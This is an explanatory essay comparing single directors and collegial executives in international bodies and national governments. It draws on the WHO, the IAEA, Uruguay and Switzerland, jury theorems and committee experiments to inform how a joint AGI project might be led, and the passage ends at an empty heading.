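# Single directors and collegial executives in international bodies, and the choice for a joint AI project

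## What is the difference between a single head and a collegial executive?

Every international organisation needs an executive, the person or group that acts for it from day to day, runs its staff and carries out its decisions. Most have a single head, usually called the director-general or secretary-general. A few have a collegial executive, or college, whose members hold authority jointly and decide as equals, with one of them as chair. Many arrangements fall between the two, since a single head may answer to a board that leaves nearly everything to the director or to one that votes on every important matter.

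A joint AI project would develop the most advanced AI under the sponsorship and oversight of several governments. None exists yet, and the choice between a single head and a collegial executive is still open. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches such a project for AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The paper raises two worries that bear on who should run it. A joint project might be more bureaucratic than one run by the United States alone, and so fall behind its competitors or blunder into disaster. It might also concentrate power more than regulated private companies would, and invite abuse of that power. A single head seems likely to make the project faster, but also seems best placed to abuse its power. The proposal has a board of governors and detailed voting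 rules, but does not specify a chief executive. The voting rules are meant mostly to keep any one country from taking control, and would not necessarily restrain a chief executive.

There are two tests for any design: effectiveness and resistance to personal domination. An effective organisation reaches sound decisions in time and carries them out. An organisation resists personal domination if it can prevent one person from deciding for it without anyone inside being able to stop or remove that person. A forceful director whom the board can promptly overrule and dismiss does not dominate, so a mild-mannered chair whom nobody can outvote or replace is a worse case.

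Effectiveness is less simple than speed, because an international body usually depends on its members to carry out its decisions. In the textbook *International Organization*, Rittberger, Zangl and Kruck describe a resulting trade-off that depends on how many votes are needed to act. When the requirement is close to unanimity, decisions come slowly or not at all, but states tend to comply, since a government that ignores a unanimous decision acts against its own vote. Majority rule makes decisions easier to reach but worsens compliance, especially among powerful states that lost the vote. Weighted voting, which gives some members more votes than others, is one way to keep powerful states cooperating, though it somewhat reduces legitimacy among weaker ones.

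### Executive, board and assembly

The assembly of an international body consists of all its members, represented by delegates who follow their governments' instructions, and is usually the highest authority. The governing board is smaller and meets more often. It directs and supervises the executive without doing the daily work. The executive heads the permanent staff, who, unlike the delegates, may not take instructions from their home governments.

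Titles are a poor guide to which organ is which. Rittberger and colleagues call the supervising board an "executive council", although it does little executing. Every member state sits on the World Bank's Board of Governors, so Amerasinghe, a scholar of international law, classes it with the UN General Assembly as a plenary organ. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also has a Board of Governors, but it is a governing board of 35 states.

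### Three designs

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a single head with wide discretion, at least in emergencies. Under Article 12 of the *International Health Regulations* (2005), as later amended, the Director-General determines whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", the WHO's formal alarm. The Director-General must consult the affected states and weigh the scientific evidence, the risk of spread and the advice of an expert Emergency Committee, but that advice is not binding. When the committee met in July 2022 to discuss the monkeypox outbreak, it reached no consensus (WHO 2022), and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, still declared an emergency.

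In May 2026 Tedros went further and declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before convening the committee. He told reporters that no Director-General had done this before and cited the need for urgent action (WHO, 2026). He had first consulted the two states, according to WHO's official statement, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

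This power is limited because the temporary recommendations that follow a declaration do not bind anyone, though Villarreal (2022) counts the Director-General's emergency powers as a major concern in WHO's relations with its member states. Outside emergencies, the post looks more ordinary. Under the World Health Assembly's *Contract of the Director-General* (2022), Tedros is subject to the authority of an Executive Board.

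The IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities and promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy, has a single head under a strong board. Its Statute places the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board of Governors, and the Director General must follow the Board's regulations. Each state on the Board has one vote. Most questions need a simple majority of those present and voting, and the budget needs two thirds. The quorum is two thirds of the Board, or 24 states, so 13 votes can be enough to settle a question by simple majority. Appointing the Director General is harder. When candidates from Japan and South Africa competed for the post in 2009, the IAEA required a two-thirds vote of the Board by secret ballot, followed by the approval of the General Conference, its assembly.

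The IAEA's board is strong, but it generally meets only five times a year, according to the agency's *Board of Governors* page. The Director General runs the agency between meetings.

The European Commission is a college of 27 members, one from each state of the European Union, and its president chairs it. According to Rittberger and colleagues, the member states propose the commissioners and the European Parliament elects them. Parliament can also dismiss them by a two-thirds vote of no confidence, but the member states cannot dismiss them.

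| Design and example | Who appoints the executive | Who decides | Threshold | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head with wide discretion: WHO, in health emergencies | World Health Assembly, on the Executive Board's nomination | The Director-General, with expert advice | None; one person decides | World Health Assembly, on the Board's proposal, for reasons of exceptional gravity |
| Single head under a strong board: IAEA | Board of Governors, with the General Conference's approval | The Board; the Director General carries out its decisions | Simple majority for most questions, two thirds for the budget | No express rule in the Statute's articles on the Board and staff |
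| College with a chair: European Commission | Member states propose, European Parliament elects | The 27 commissioners together | Majority of the members | European Parliament, by two thirds |

Dismissal rules vary considerably even among single heads. The WHO can remove its Director-General only if the Board proposes it and the Assembly, after hearing the Director-General, agrees that the reasons are grave enough. The contract then requires at least six months' notice, which is a long time if the head is being dismissed for no longer listening to the governing bodies. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that governments set up in the 1960s, had a much shorter procedure. Its agreement, as reprinted in Law Insider's *Director General Sample Clauses*, let the board of governors remove the director general for cause "on its own authority", although the assembly had to confirm the appointment.

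### Sworn members and delegates

Colleges differ in whom their members serve. In some, members are sworn to serve the organisation. European Commissioners come from the member states but owe their duty to the Union, and no government may instruct them. Members of the European Central Bank's Governing Council are likewise not supposed to represent their countries.

The UN Security Council is a college of delegates from fifteen states, each of whom votes as their government decides. A decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it unless it is procedural. The Council does more than supervise the UN's staff, since it can impose sanctions or authorise force. In 1960 the Soviet Union proposed putting a college of delegates at the head of the staff too, by replacing the Secretary-General with three people representing three groups of states.

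The choice between sworn members and government delegates affects both effectiveness and resistance to domination. A sworn member can hear an argument, change position and vote in one morning. A delegate may have to consult their government first, and that government may care more about an unrelated dispute, which makes the college less effective. But delegates may make the college harder to dominate, because they have their governments' backing and its president can neither promote nor fire them. Sworn members lack that backing, so their independence protects them from governments but less so from a president who controls their portfolios and prospects.

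### Equal on paper

The political scientist Thomas Baylis defined collegial leadership as joint decision-making by a small face-to-face group, with "no single member dominating" how decisions begin or end. Andeweg (2024), in *Political executives*, objects that this definition conflates how equal the members are with whether they decide as a group or leave each member to run a department alone.

A college in the full sense needs both equality among its members and joint decision, and it can decay by losing either one. National cabinets can have one without the other. The seven members of the Swiss Federal Council are close to equal, and the chair rotates every year, but Andeweg classes the council as fragmented because its members act largely as heads of their own departments. Swedish single-party cabinets decide collectively in informal meetings, but the prime minister dominates them.

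The loss of joint decision-making gets less notice because it can happen without anyone seizing power. Ministers often follow a tacit rule of non-interference because they lack the time and staff to study a colleague's proposals and fear that the colleague would interfere in return. A member with an important portfolio can then decide alone on matters that formally belong to everyone. Loss of equality is the more familiar problem. In most parliamentary cabinets, the prime minister's vote counts for no more than any other, except to break a tie, but the prime minister may also hire and fire the other voters.

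The formal powers also do not settle the matter, because their use depends on who has political backing. In France, the standard example, the president governs when the president's supporters hold the majority in parliament, but the prime minister governs when opponents hold it, under the same constitution. Scholars disagree about how to interpret such cases. Sun (2025), in *Constitutional Crossroads*, contrasts Arend Lijphart, who classifies governments largely by who leads in practice, with Matthew Shugart, who starts from the written rules and asks what behaviour they produce. Someone designing a new body has to start from the rules, as there is no practice yet to observe, and then still has to ask who would lead in practice.

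International bodies have no governing parties, but a powerful member state can get the head removed. In 2002 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons removed its director-general, José Bustani, before his fixed term ended, at the insistence of the United States. An international labour tribunal later set the decision aside, but Bustani did not get the job back. *Casenote*, a commentary on the ruling, treats it as a possible new direction in the law.

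Many political scientists think real power in national executives has been moving from the group to its leader, a shift known as presidentialisation. Andeweg judges that the literature on balance supports this idea, though more through the impressions of country experts than through measurements over time. It is therefore reasonable to suspect such a shift in any collegial executive, but the idea is a weak basis for predicting what a particular one will do.

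### Four routes to domination

A person who comes to dominate an organisation seldom needs a new rule saying so. The ordinary powers of the post will do.

Agenda control is the power to choose which proposals come to a decision, and when. Whoever holds it can delay a vote they would lose until their opponents are absent or tired. One body can also hold this power over another. In most fields, the governments of the European Union cannot pass a law that the Commission has not proposed, even if they all want it.

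A part-time board knows largely what the executive tells it, which gives the executive a subtler form of control. Rittberger and colleagues credit the UN Secretary-General's reports on Bosnia and Sudan with a decisive effect on the Security Council. The same dependence can shield a head from scrutiny. When WHO's members finally agreed on a procedure for investigating their own Director-General, they gave an internal oversight office the job of recommending whether to open a case. Health Policy Watch's *WHA Approves First-Ever Procedure for Investigating a WHO Director General* identifies this as a loophole because the office operates under the Director-General, although it also reports to the Executive Board once a year.

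Control of appointments makes the other routes easier. The IAEA's Director General is responsible for appointing the staff. This is sensible, because the Board's 35 governments would struggle to agree on every post, but it means that the people who draft the papers and check the accounts owe their jobs to the person the Board is supposed to supervise. In a college, a president who chooses the members or assigns their portfolios has similar power.

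The last route is to act first. A head announces a position, signs a contract or starts an operation, and colleagues must then either go along or publicly repudiate their own organisation. Tedros's Ebola declaration took this form, though he had a good reason and a rule allowed it. The experts could still advise on how to respond to the emergency, but he had already declared it. WHO can end an emergency when the facts change, but colleagues cannot reverse some first moves, such as releasing a secret.

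## What is the case for a single head, and does national experience bear it out?

The ability to act first makes an executive dangerous, but it is also much of the reason people want one. Alexander Hamilton made the classic case for a single head in *The Federalist 70* (1788), while urging New Yorkers to accept the proposed United States Constitution. He claimed that one person at the top is both more effective and safer than a group.

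### Hamilton's argument

Hamilton argues that an executive needs energy above all, because a government that carries out its decisions feebly is a bad government, however good its constitution is on paper. He says energy requires unity, a long enough term, secure financial support and sufficient powers. His essay is about unity. A constitution can destroy it by giving equal authority to two or more magistrates, as Rome did with its two consuls, or by requiring a single magistrate to obtain the consent of a council, as several American states did.

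Hamilton argued that a single head helps because "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" come more easily to one man than to any larger number. He thought nobody would dispute this, but experimenters have since tested whether groups are slower.

He also argues that people who share an office as equals come to envy and dislike each other. They oppose a plan because they had no part in making it, and if they were consulted but overruled, pride drives them to make it fail. This does limited harm in a legislature, where delay can prevent rash laws and a vote ends the matter. But in an executive, the losers can obstruct a measure at every step, even in wartime, and citizens may split into factions behind different members.

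A plural executive also hides faults. When something goes wrong, each member can claim that the others overruled him or that nothing better would have passed. In New York the governor shared the power of appointment with a council. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed his nominations, and the public could not tell whom to punish.

The claim that a single executive is safer follows from this, because the public can watch one person more closely than several, and one person has less influence than several who combine. A plural executive protects liberty only if it has too many members to combine easily, and nobody wanted one that large. The councils proposed at the time had six to twelve members. Hamilton thought an "artful leader" could unite a group of that size, and Rome's decemvirs, who usurped power, had numbered ten.

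Hamilton more or less admitted that he had little evidence for any of this. The Roman consuls had quarrelled less than he would have expected, which he attributed to the patricians' common struggle against the plebeians and to the custom of sending one consul to the provinces.

### Vetoes and closed doors

The argument about obstruction is strongest where each member has a veto. Two equal magistrates cannot form a majority if they disagree, so either can block a decision, and a governor who needs a council's consent is in much the same position. Nine people who decide by majority can outvote an obstructor. The vote then settles the question, as Hamilton says it does in a legislature, unless the loser runs the department that must carry out the decision. Even with majority voting, the members still have to meet and hear each other out, and more people have to keep each secret.

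The argument about blame depends on secret votes. If a council publishes its votes, members can no longer credibly say "my colleagues overruled me" about decisions they supported, but the council loses some of the secrecy that Hamilton valued. Even then, the votes may not show who drafted a bad plan or kept a crucial fact from the others.

The objections that a council's members will quarrel and that they will conspire are also in some tension. Constant fighting makes a council slow, but it also makes the council hard for a usurper to use. Once an artful leader has united the members, the council is dangerous but no longer slow. A council can go from one condition to the other, but it can hardly have both problems in full at the same time.

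A single head is easy to watch, but that provides safety only if the watchers can act on what they see. Hamilton named dependence on the people and responsibility as the two conditions of safety in a republic. Because nobody could hold the British king responsible, Hamilton thought it wise to give the king a council that answered for its advice. By the same reasoning, any single head whom nobody can readily punish or remove should have such a council.

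### The case for a council

José Batlle y Ordóñez, twice president of Uruguay, proposed in 1913 to replace his own office with a council of nine. In a newspaper column quoted in *Tres experimentos constitucionales*, by the political scientist Daniel Chasquetti, Batlle argued that the existing constitution left the country exposed to bad luck. At any time it could get a president with bad intentions, who would destroy its institutions and set up a dictatorship.

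The fear was reasonable. By Chasquetti's count, 23 people held the presidency in Uruguay's first forty years, and only eight had won it by constitutional procedures. The constitution contained the usual checks and balances, but the jurist Héctor Gros Espiel, in *El Ejecutivo colegiado en el Uruguay*, describes presidents who were all-powerful throughout the nineteenth century and in effect chose the parliament. Parliamentary oversight of a president does little good when the members owe him their seats.

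A made-up example shows the appeal of sharing power among several people. Suppose one politician in ten would abuse supreme power. A single president is then a one-in-ten risk. If the members of a nine-person council are independent of each other, would-be abusers will form a majority in only about one council in 1,100. Hamilton's warning about an artful leader casts doubt on that independence. Nine members who owe their seats to one patron are not much safer than the patron alone.

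Batlle's opponents had a similar worry about his party, which a council could entrench even if it guarded against rule by one man. Under his plan, voters would replace only one councillor a year, so the opposition would have to win at least four elections in a row to gain a majority. His opponents called the plan a Uruguayan "porfiriato", after Porfirio Díaz, who had held power in Mexico for three decades.

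### Half a council, 1919–1933

Batlle's opponents won the election to the constituent convention in 1916, but his supporters won the parliamentary election a few months later, so neither camp could impose its constitution. In October 1917 the two sides agreed to keep the president and add a council.

The president served a four-year term, commanded the armed forces and kept control of foreign affairs, defence and the interior. Most other business, including education, public works and finance, went to a National Council of Administration. Voters directly elected its nine members to six-year terms, three every two years, with two of those seats going to the leading party and one to the runner-up. The Council decided ordinary matters by majority, but it needed a two-thirds vote to proceed with a bill on the budget, taxes or foreign trade if the president objected.

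The two main parties, the Colorados and the National Party, had fought a civil war as recently as 1904. Gros Espiel credits the Council with pacifying the country, because people who had fought each other now discussed government business together. Hamilton's theory gives no reason to expect such an achievement. But the Council may not deserve all the credit, since the same constitution introduced the secret ballot and proportional representation, which gave the losers another reason to stay peaceful.

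The Council also had the quarrels Hamilton predicted. Its members included former presidents and party leaders, and Chasquetti describes constant conflicts that interested the public but had little to do with the Council's mundane business. The arrangement worked better when the president kept a low profile, which Gabriel Terra, who took office in 1931 during an economic crisis, did not do. Early in 1933 he proposed a referendum on reforming the constitution and wanted to abolish the Council. When his opponents in parliament blocked him, he resorted to emergency measures, which parliament also rejected. On 31 March he staged a coup with the support of the smaller Colorado factions and the largest faction of the National Party.

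Terra's coup is hard to count simply as a failure of collegial government. The divided executive did deadlock in the middle of a crisis, as Hamilton would have predicted, but it was the single head who seized power. The constitution had left him in control of the army, and the Council could obstruct him but had no means of stopping him.

His constitution of 1934 kept a collegial element. The president normally acted with the minister responsible, but any minister could bring a matter before the whole cabinet, where the president had one vote and the power to break ties. The country broke with its constitution again in 1942, also under a president.

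### Nine equals, 1952–1967

In 1951 a new president, Andrés Martínez Trueba, used his inaugural speech to propose a fully collegial executive, which meant abolishing his own office. Some of his allies in the Colorado Party wanted to honour Batlle, who had died in 1929, and others wanted to stop Batlle's nephew from becoming president again. The leader of the National Party, Luis Alberto de Herrera, had opposed collegial government for decades but changed his mind because his party seemed unable to win the presidency. He reportedly told a colleague that he meant to get into the neighbour's henhouse and eat some of the hens. Voters approved the change by 232,075 to 197,684, on a turnout of 37 percent.

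The new National Council of Government had nine members, all elected together for four years. Six seats went to the winning party and three to the runner-up. The first four people on the majority's list each chaired the Council for a year in turn. The chair had no casting vote and could decide nothing alone. Uruguayans joked that the only presidential power left was ringing the bell. The Council appointed and dismissed ministers by simple majority. Parliament could force out a minister for bad policy, but it could remove a councillor only by impeachment.

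The Council met about twice a week and published a summary of its debates within hours, with each councillor's reasons. Gros Espiel counted himself among Batlle's adversaries, but after ten years of the system he found much to praise. About 90 percent of decisions were unanimous, and in many of the others the majority took up the minority's criticisms. This suggests that members seldom opposed each other out of pride. Much of the business must have been routine, though, so the 90 percent figure is weaker evidence about the decisions that mattered most.

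The Council also helped to bring about a change of government in 1958, when the Colorados, in power since 1865, lost to the National Party. Gros Espiel thinks sharing the executive made this possible, because the opposition could see and criticise the government from the inside. The National Party had also reunited by then, which must have helped.

Gros Espiel, however, reports that the Council was slow and indecisive. These problems got worse as the economy did. From 1959 rival factions of the National Party split the six majority seats, three each at first and four and two after the next election, so majorities were hard to find. The historian Benjamín Nahum, whom Chasquetti quotes, writes that questions such as the exchange rate and the budget needed quick or confidential decisions. The Council had to consult several factions first, and often acted too late or badly.

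Gros Espiel thought that a president would have done about as badly as the council with parties so incoherent, though he conceded that a council makes indecision more likely. In 1958 and 1962 voters rejected proposals to bring back the presidency. They accepted one in 1966, when nearly every faction of the two big parties wanted it. The new president had more power than the presidents of the 1940s, including the right to send parliament urgent bills that became law automatically if parliament missed the deadline.

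The second council ended with a vote. The single presidency that replaced it lasted six years before Uruguay fell under a dictatorship, which *Constitutional Reforms and Political Turnover in Uruguay* (Altman, Buquet and Luna, 2011) dates from 1973 to 1985. The timing alone does not show that the single presidency was to blame, and Chasquetti points out that the same basic design has worked well since 1985.

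### A fictional Uruguay

Historical accounts have tended to attribute weak decisions and the decline of democracy to collegial executives. In *Checking Executive Personalism* (2020), David Altman tested the claim about democracy. Uruguay is the only robust democracy to have alternated twice between a single head and a collegial executive, so Altman used the synthetic control method to compare it with a fictional Uruguay.

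The technique makes up for the lack of a twin country. The researcher takes a group of countries that did not adopt the reform and gives each a weight, choosing the weights so that the weighted average follows the real country as closely as possible in the years before the reform. The average then stands in for what would have happened without it. If *D* is a country's score for democracy, the estimated effect in a given year is

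*D*(Uruguay) − [*w*₁*D*(country 1) + *w*₂*D*(country 2) + …],

where the weights *w* are zero or positive and add up to one. A real Uruguay that fell well below the fictional one after adopting a council would support the critics, and one that rose above it would support Batlle. Altman found that collegial government had no impact on Uruguay's level of democracy.

Uruguay alone is enough to refute the claim that a collegial executive must ruin a democracy, but not to show that such executives are harmless in general. Even for Uruguay, there are reasons for caution. Good comparison countries are scarce. When Vanger's *Uruguay Introduces Government by Committee* appeared in 1954, every other country in South America had a president who either was a dictator or had at some time ruled like one. The 1918 reform also coincided with the introduction of the secret ballot, so their effects are hard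 to separate. Finally, Uruguay adopted its councils when rival parties were willing to share power, and that willingness is probably good for democracy under any executive.

The comparison may also not capture effects that appear later. Katz (2021), in *La Suiza de America*, argues that the constitution of 1918 was short-lived but helped to build lasting popular support for the rule of law. If so, later presidents benefited from an earlier council's work.

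Most importantly, a country's level of democracy does not measure the quality of its executive. Uruguay's Council of the 1960s could have been very slow without making the country less democratic. The result therefore bears on Hamilton's claim that a plural executive endangers liberty, but hardly at all on his claims about energy.

### The Swiss Federal Council

Batlle took his idea partly from Switzerland, where a council of seven has governed since 1848. Altman (2008) found in *Collegiate Executives and Direct Democracy in Switzerland and Uruguay* that similar institutions had produced quite different results in the two countries. He concluded that the effects of institutions depend on context and that a country cannot simply copy them.

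The conclusion is plausible, but the two councils also differed in design.

| | Uruguay, 1952–1967 | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine: six from the winning party, three from the runner-up | Seven, from the four largest parties |
| Who chooses them | Voters, all at once, every four years | Parliament, every four years; it almost always keeps sitting members |
| Chair | Rotates yearly; no casting vote | Rotates yearly; double vote in a tie |
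| Ministries | Separate ministers | Each member heads a department |
| Debates | Summary published within hours | Secret for 30 years |

Members of the Swiss government have little reason to play to the public. They serve for more than ten years on average, according to *One for all, all for one* (Swissinfo), and *Why the Swiss government doesn't need to fear a no-confidence vote* (O'Sullivan 2026) reports that parliament cannot remove them with a vote of no confidence. All seven must publicly defend the decisions they have taken together. In 2023, for example, the environment minister, Albert Rösti, backed a climate law that his own party opposed. Uruguay's minority councillors, by contrast, had more reason to play to the public, because their party hoped to win the next election and everyone could read what they had said that morning.

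The Swiss Federal Council tries to decide by consensus, yet it handles some 2,500 items a year, nearly all of them at one regular weekly meeting, according to its *Decision-making*. It can do so because the departments settle most of their differences beforehand. The Council's *Federal Council meeting* explains that uncontested items go on an orange list, which members usually approve quickly, while politically important ones go on a white list for individual discussion. In an emergency, the Council can issue temporary ordinances without waiting for parliament. It is still not as quick as a president, but it shows that an executive with several members need not be paralysed as Uruguay's was.

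Hamilton's point about blame has held up better. The political analyst Michael Hermann, cited by Swissinfo, writes that Switzerland has a "responsibility deficit" because everybody and nobody takes the decisions. The collapse of Credit Suisse in March 2023 is a useful test. According to the Swiss Parliament (2024), a parliamentary committee blamed the bank's own leaders and found that no misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis. But it criticised a member of the Federal Council by name. SwissCommunity's *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle* reports the committee's finding that Ueli Maurer, the finance minister until the end of 2022, had not kept the other members properly informed and had cancelled an emergency meeting at short notice. Maurer rejected the allegations and said he had wanted to prevent leaks.

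An investigator can therefore find out who did what in a collegial government, but this committee took eighteen months, and by then Maurer had been out of office for two years. His defence also fits what Hamilton says about secrecy. If a minister withholds information from colleagues because one of them might talk to the press, the seven are no longer deciding together as the constitution requires.

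### How far states resemble international bodies

A national president faces voters, courts and close press coverage, while the head of an international body answers to governments. Governments have expert staff and can withhold money, which in some ways makes them better overseers than voters. But they are few and meet seldom, and any of them may protect a head who serves its interests. Dismissing a head can also be difficult, as it is at the WHO. Hamilton's claim that one person is the safer choice depends on a kind of accountability that many international bodies lack. His remarks on the British king would apply to some of them better than his remarks on the American president.

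National coups are a poor guide to how one person might take over an international body. As Uruguay's president, Terra commanded an army. Most directors-general have only a staff, so they are more likely to gain control through information and appointments. The history of Uruguay's presidents offers little evidence about either method.

A single head's energy is also less useful in an international body. A president can decide in an hour and send orders to officials the same day, but a director-general depends on the member states to carry out a decision.

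An international body already has the factions that Hamilton feared a plural executive would create, because its members come from states with rival interests. A single head has to come from one of those states. The closest national parallel is probably Uruguay's first council, which gave seats to two parties that had recently been at war. A seat gave the opposition a reason to stop fighting, and it might give a wary state a reason to stay in an international body. But a dissatisfied state can usually leave, whereas the Uruguayan parties had to share a country whether or not the council worked.

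## Do committees decide more slowly or less well than individuals?

Economists have used laboratory experiments to test Hamilton's claim about speed and whether groups decide better than individuals. The mathematical reason to expect better decisions from groups dates from Hamilton's time.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, considered a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose that each of *N* members is right with probability *p*, and that *N* is odd, so there are no ties. Suppose also that the votes are independent, which means that one member's mistake makes a mistake by another no more likely. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, give the probability that the majority is right as

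*P* = Σ C(*N*, *h*) × *p*ʰ × (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ʰ, summed from *h* = (*N* + 1)/2 to *h* = *N*.

Here *h* is the number of members who vote correctly, and C(*N*, *h*) is the number of ways to pick *h* members out of *N*. If three members are each right with probability 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784. The same calculation gives 0.837 for five members and 0.901 for nine.

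Condorcet's theorem generalises this. If *p* is above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, as when a question misleads most people, a larger group is less likely to be right, and the probability approaches 0. Nine members who are each right with probability 0.3 reach the right answer by majority less than 10 percent of the time, so any one of them would do better alone.

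Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge 2026) uses a standard model in which each member copies an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgment. If the leader is as competent as everyone else, a member votes correctly with probability *p* + π(1 − *p*) when the leader is right and *p* − π*p* when the leader is wrong. With *p* at 0.7 and members who copy half the time, these probabilities are 0.85 and 0.35. The fourth column below comes from putting each into the binomial formula and weighting the results by how often the leader is right or wrong.

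| Members | Independent, each right 70% of the time | Same, but each copies the leader one time in five | Same, but each copies the leader half the time | Independent, each right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.775 | 0.742 | 0.216 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.163 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.864 | 0.748 | 0.099 |
| Very many | close to 1 | close to 1 | close to 0.7 | close to 0 |

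When members copy their leader half the time, most of the gain disappears, and nine members do slightly worse than five because a bigger group follows its leader more reliably, even when the leader is wrong. Karge shows that the correlation between any two votes in this model is π², so copying half the time produces a correlation of only 0.25. When members are less competent, even less copying is enough to remove the gain. In an example from Grofman and colleagues, a large group is no better than its leader when members are right 60 percent of the time and copy only one time in five.

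This is a second reason to worry about presidentialisation, because a college whose members defer to their president loses much of the accuracy that might justify the trouble of having a college.

Committee members can make the same mistakes without copying each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that a secret ballot stops votes from influencing each other but does not make them independent, because the voters may have read the same misleading evidence. In a more realistic version of the theorem, even an enormous group is right only about as often as the evidence points the right way. If the evidence misleads people one time in five, the group cannot be right much more than 80 percent of the time. The governments on the IAEA's board may reason separately, but if they all rely on the same report from the Director General, an error in it can mislead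 them all.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that pairs of open-weight models from different families often err together. If each agent is right 80 percent of the time, the measured correlations would leave between 21 and 90 percent of a single agent's error in place, even in an infinitely large committee. Unanimous approval can be a warning sign if errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

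### Unequal members and higher thresholds

The argument for a single head is stronger if one person is clearly a better judge than the rest. Grofman and colleagues consider a group of five in which two members are right 90 percent of the time and three are right 60 percent of the time. A simple majority of the five is right only about 88 percent of the time, less often than either of the two best members alone. The group does best, at 93 percent, if the two best members have one vote each and the other three decide a third vote by majority among themselves.

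Weighted voting can improve decisions as well as keep powerful members cooperating, provided that more competent members get more weight. Weighting votes by financial share improves decisions only if the states that pay more also judge better. Letting the best person decide has a similar problem, because somebody has to identify that person in advance.

Requiring more than a simple majority also affects how well a group decides. According to *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025), for a large group with a supermajority rule to outperform a randomly chosen member, its members' average chance of being right must exceed the required share of votes. If members are right 60 percent of the time and vote independently, the right answer will usually get about 60 percent of a large group's votes. That is enough under majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule, which would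 leave the group taking no action. Whether that does harm depends on whether inaction is safe.

### The urn experiment

Alan Blinder left his post as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the United States central bank, thinking that committees tend to be "inertial". Blinder and Morgan (2000) tested this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, expecting to confirm it. They ran two experiments in which the same people made decisions alone and in groups of five.

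In the first, 100 students, mostly Princeton undergraduates, drew balls from an electronic urn. At the start, half the balls were blue and half were red. At a random point within the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70 percent of one colour and 30 percent of the other. The students did not know when this would happen or which colour would become more common. They could draw as many balls as they liked, up to 40, before guessing that colour.

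The score for a round was 40 + 60*C* − *L*, where *C* was 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and *L*, the decision lag, was the number of draws between the change and the guess. A guess made seven draws after the change scored 93 if correct and 33 if wrong. Guessing before the change also lost a point per draw. Each student played 30 rounds alone and 60 in a group, in alternating blocks. Half of the group rounds required a majority and half required unanimity.

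Groups averaged 86.8 points and individuals 83.7, an advantage of 3.7 percent. Blinder and Morgan calculated that even a perfect strategy could not average more than 89.25, so the groups closed more than half of the gap between individuals and that maximum. Groups guessed the right colour 89.3 percent of the time, against 84.3 percent for individuals. They waited 6.6 draws on average, against 6.4 for individuals, a difference that chance could easily explain.

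The jury theorem implies a much larger gain in accuracy. Five independent people who are each right 84.3 percent of the time would be right by majority about 97 percent of the time. But the students in a group all saw the same balls, so an unlucky run of red misled all five. They could correct each other's reasoning but had no separate evidence to pool. Part of the groups' advantage came from the students' inexperience. When Blinder and Morgan dropped the first ten rounds of each kind of play, the advantage fell to 2.3 percent.

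### The simulated central bank

The second experiment used another 20 groups of five students, all of whom had taken a macroeconomics course. They set the interest rate in a simulated economy for 20 quarters, trying to keep unemployment at 5 percent and inflation at 2 percent. A higher rate raised unemployment one quarter later and lowered inflation the quarter after that, but the students did not know the exact lags. Sometime in the first ten quarters, demand permanently rose or fell. The students had to notice this change among smaller random disturbances and respond before the economy drifted away from its targets.

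Each quarter's score was 100 − 10|*U* − 5| − 10|π − 2|, where *U* is unemployment and π now stands for inflation, both in percent. Missing either target by a tenth of a percentage point therefore lowered the score by one point. Each change in the interest rate took off ten points, to discourage frequent changes.

| | Urn: individuals | Urn: groups | Central bank: individuals | Central bank: groups |
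|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 83.7 | 86.8 | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Right colour, or first rate change in the right direction | 84.3% | 89.3% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Average decision lag | 6.4 draws | 6.6 draws | 2.45 quarters | 2.30 quarters |

The group advantage was 3.5 percent, almost the same as with the urn. The groups' scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points compared with 10.1 for individuals. For an organisation whose worst decisions could be disastrous, this smaller variation may matter more than the higher average score.

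Blinder and Morgan concluded that groups are no slower than individuals, but they measured slowness by how much new information a group needed before it acted. They kept no systematic record of elapsed time, though they were "quite certain" that the groups took longer. Their measure suits a central bank, which gets new data every few weeks and can spend an afternoon arguing. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that groups delay because they always want more data, but they barely test Hamilton's claim about "dispatch", which is that one person can act sooner in an emergency. They also left out the time needed to convene a group, since the students were already in the room.

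### Majority rule and unanimity

Blinder and Morgan expected a unanimity requirement to slow the groups down. In the urn game, however, groups were slightly quicker under unanimity, taking 6.34 draws against 6.85 under majority rule. In the central-bank game they were slightly slower under unanimity, taking 2.4 quarters against 2.2, but the difference was not significant. The quality of decisions was practically the same under both rules in both games.

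An observer could hardly tell which rule a group was using. Once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always went along at once, and one group unanimously agreed to decide by majority vote. The experiments therefore show that requiring unanimity does little harm among people who don't mind giving way. But no student was in the position of a government that expects to lose from a decision and so has every reason to veto it.

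### Voting and learning from one another

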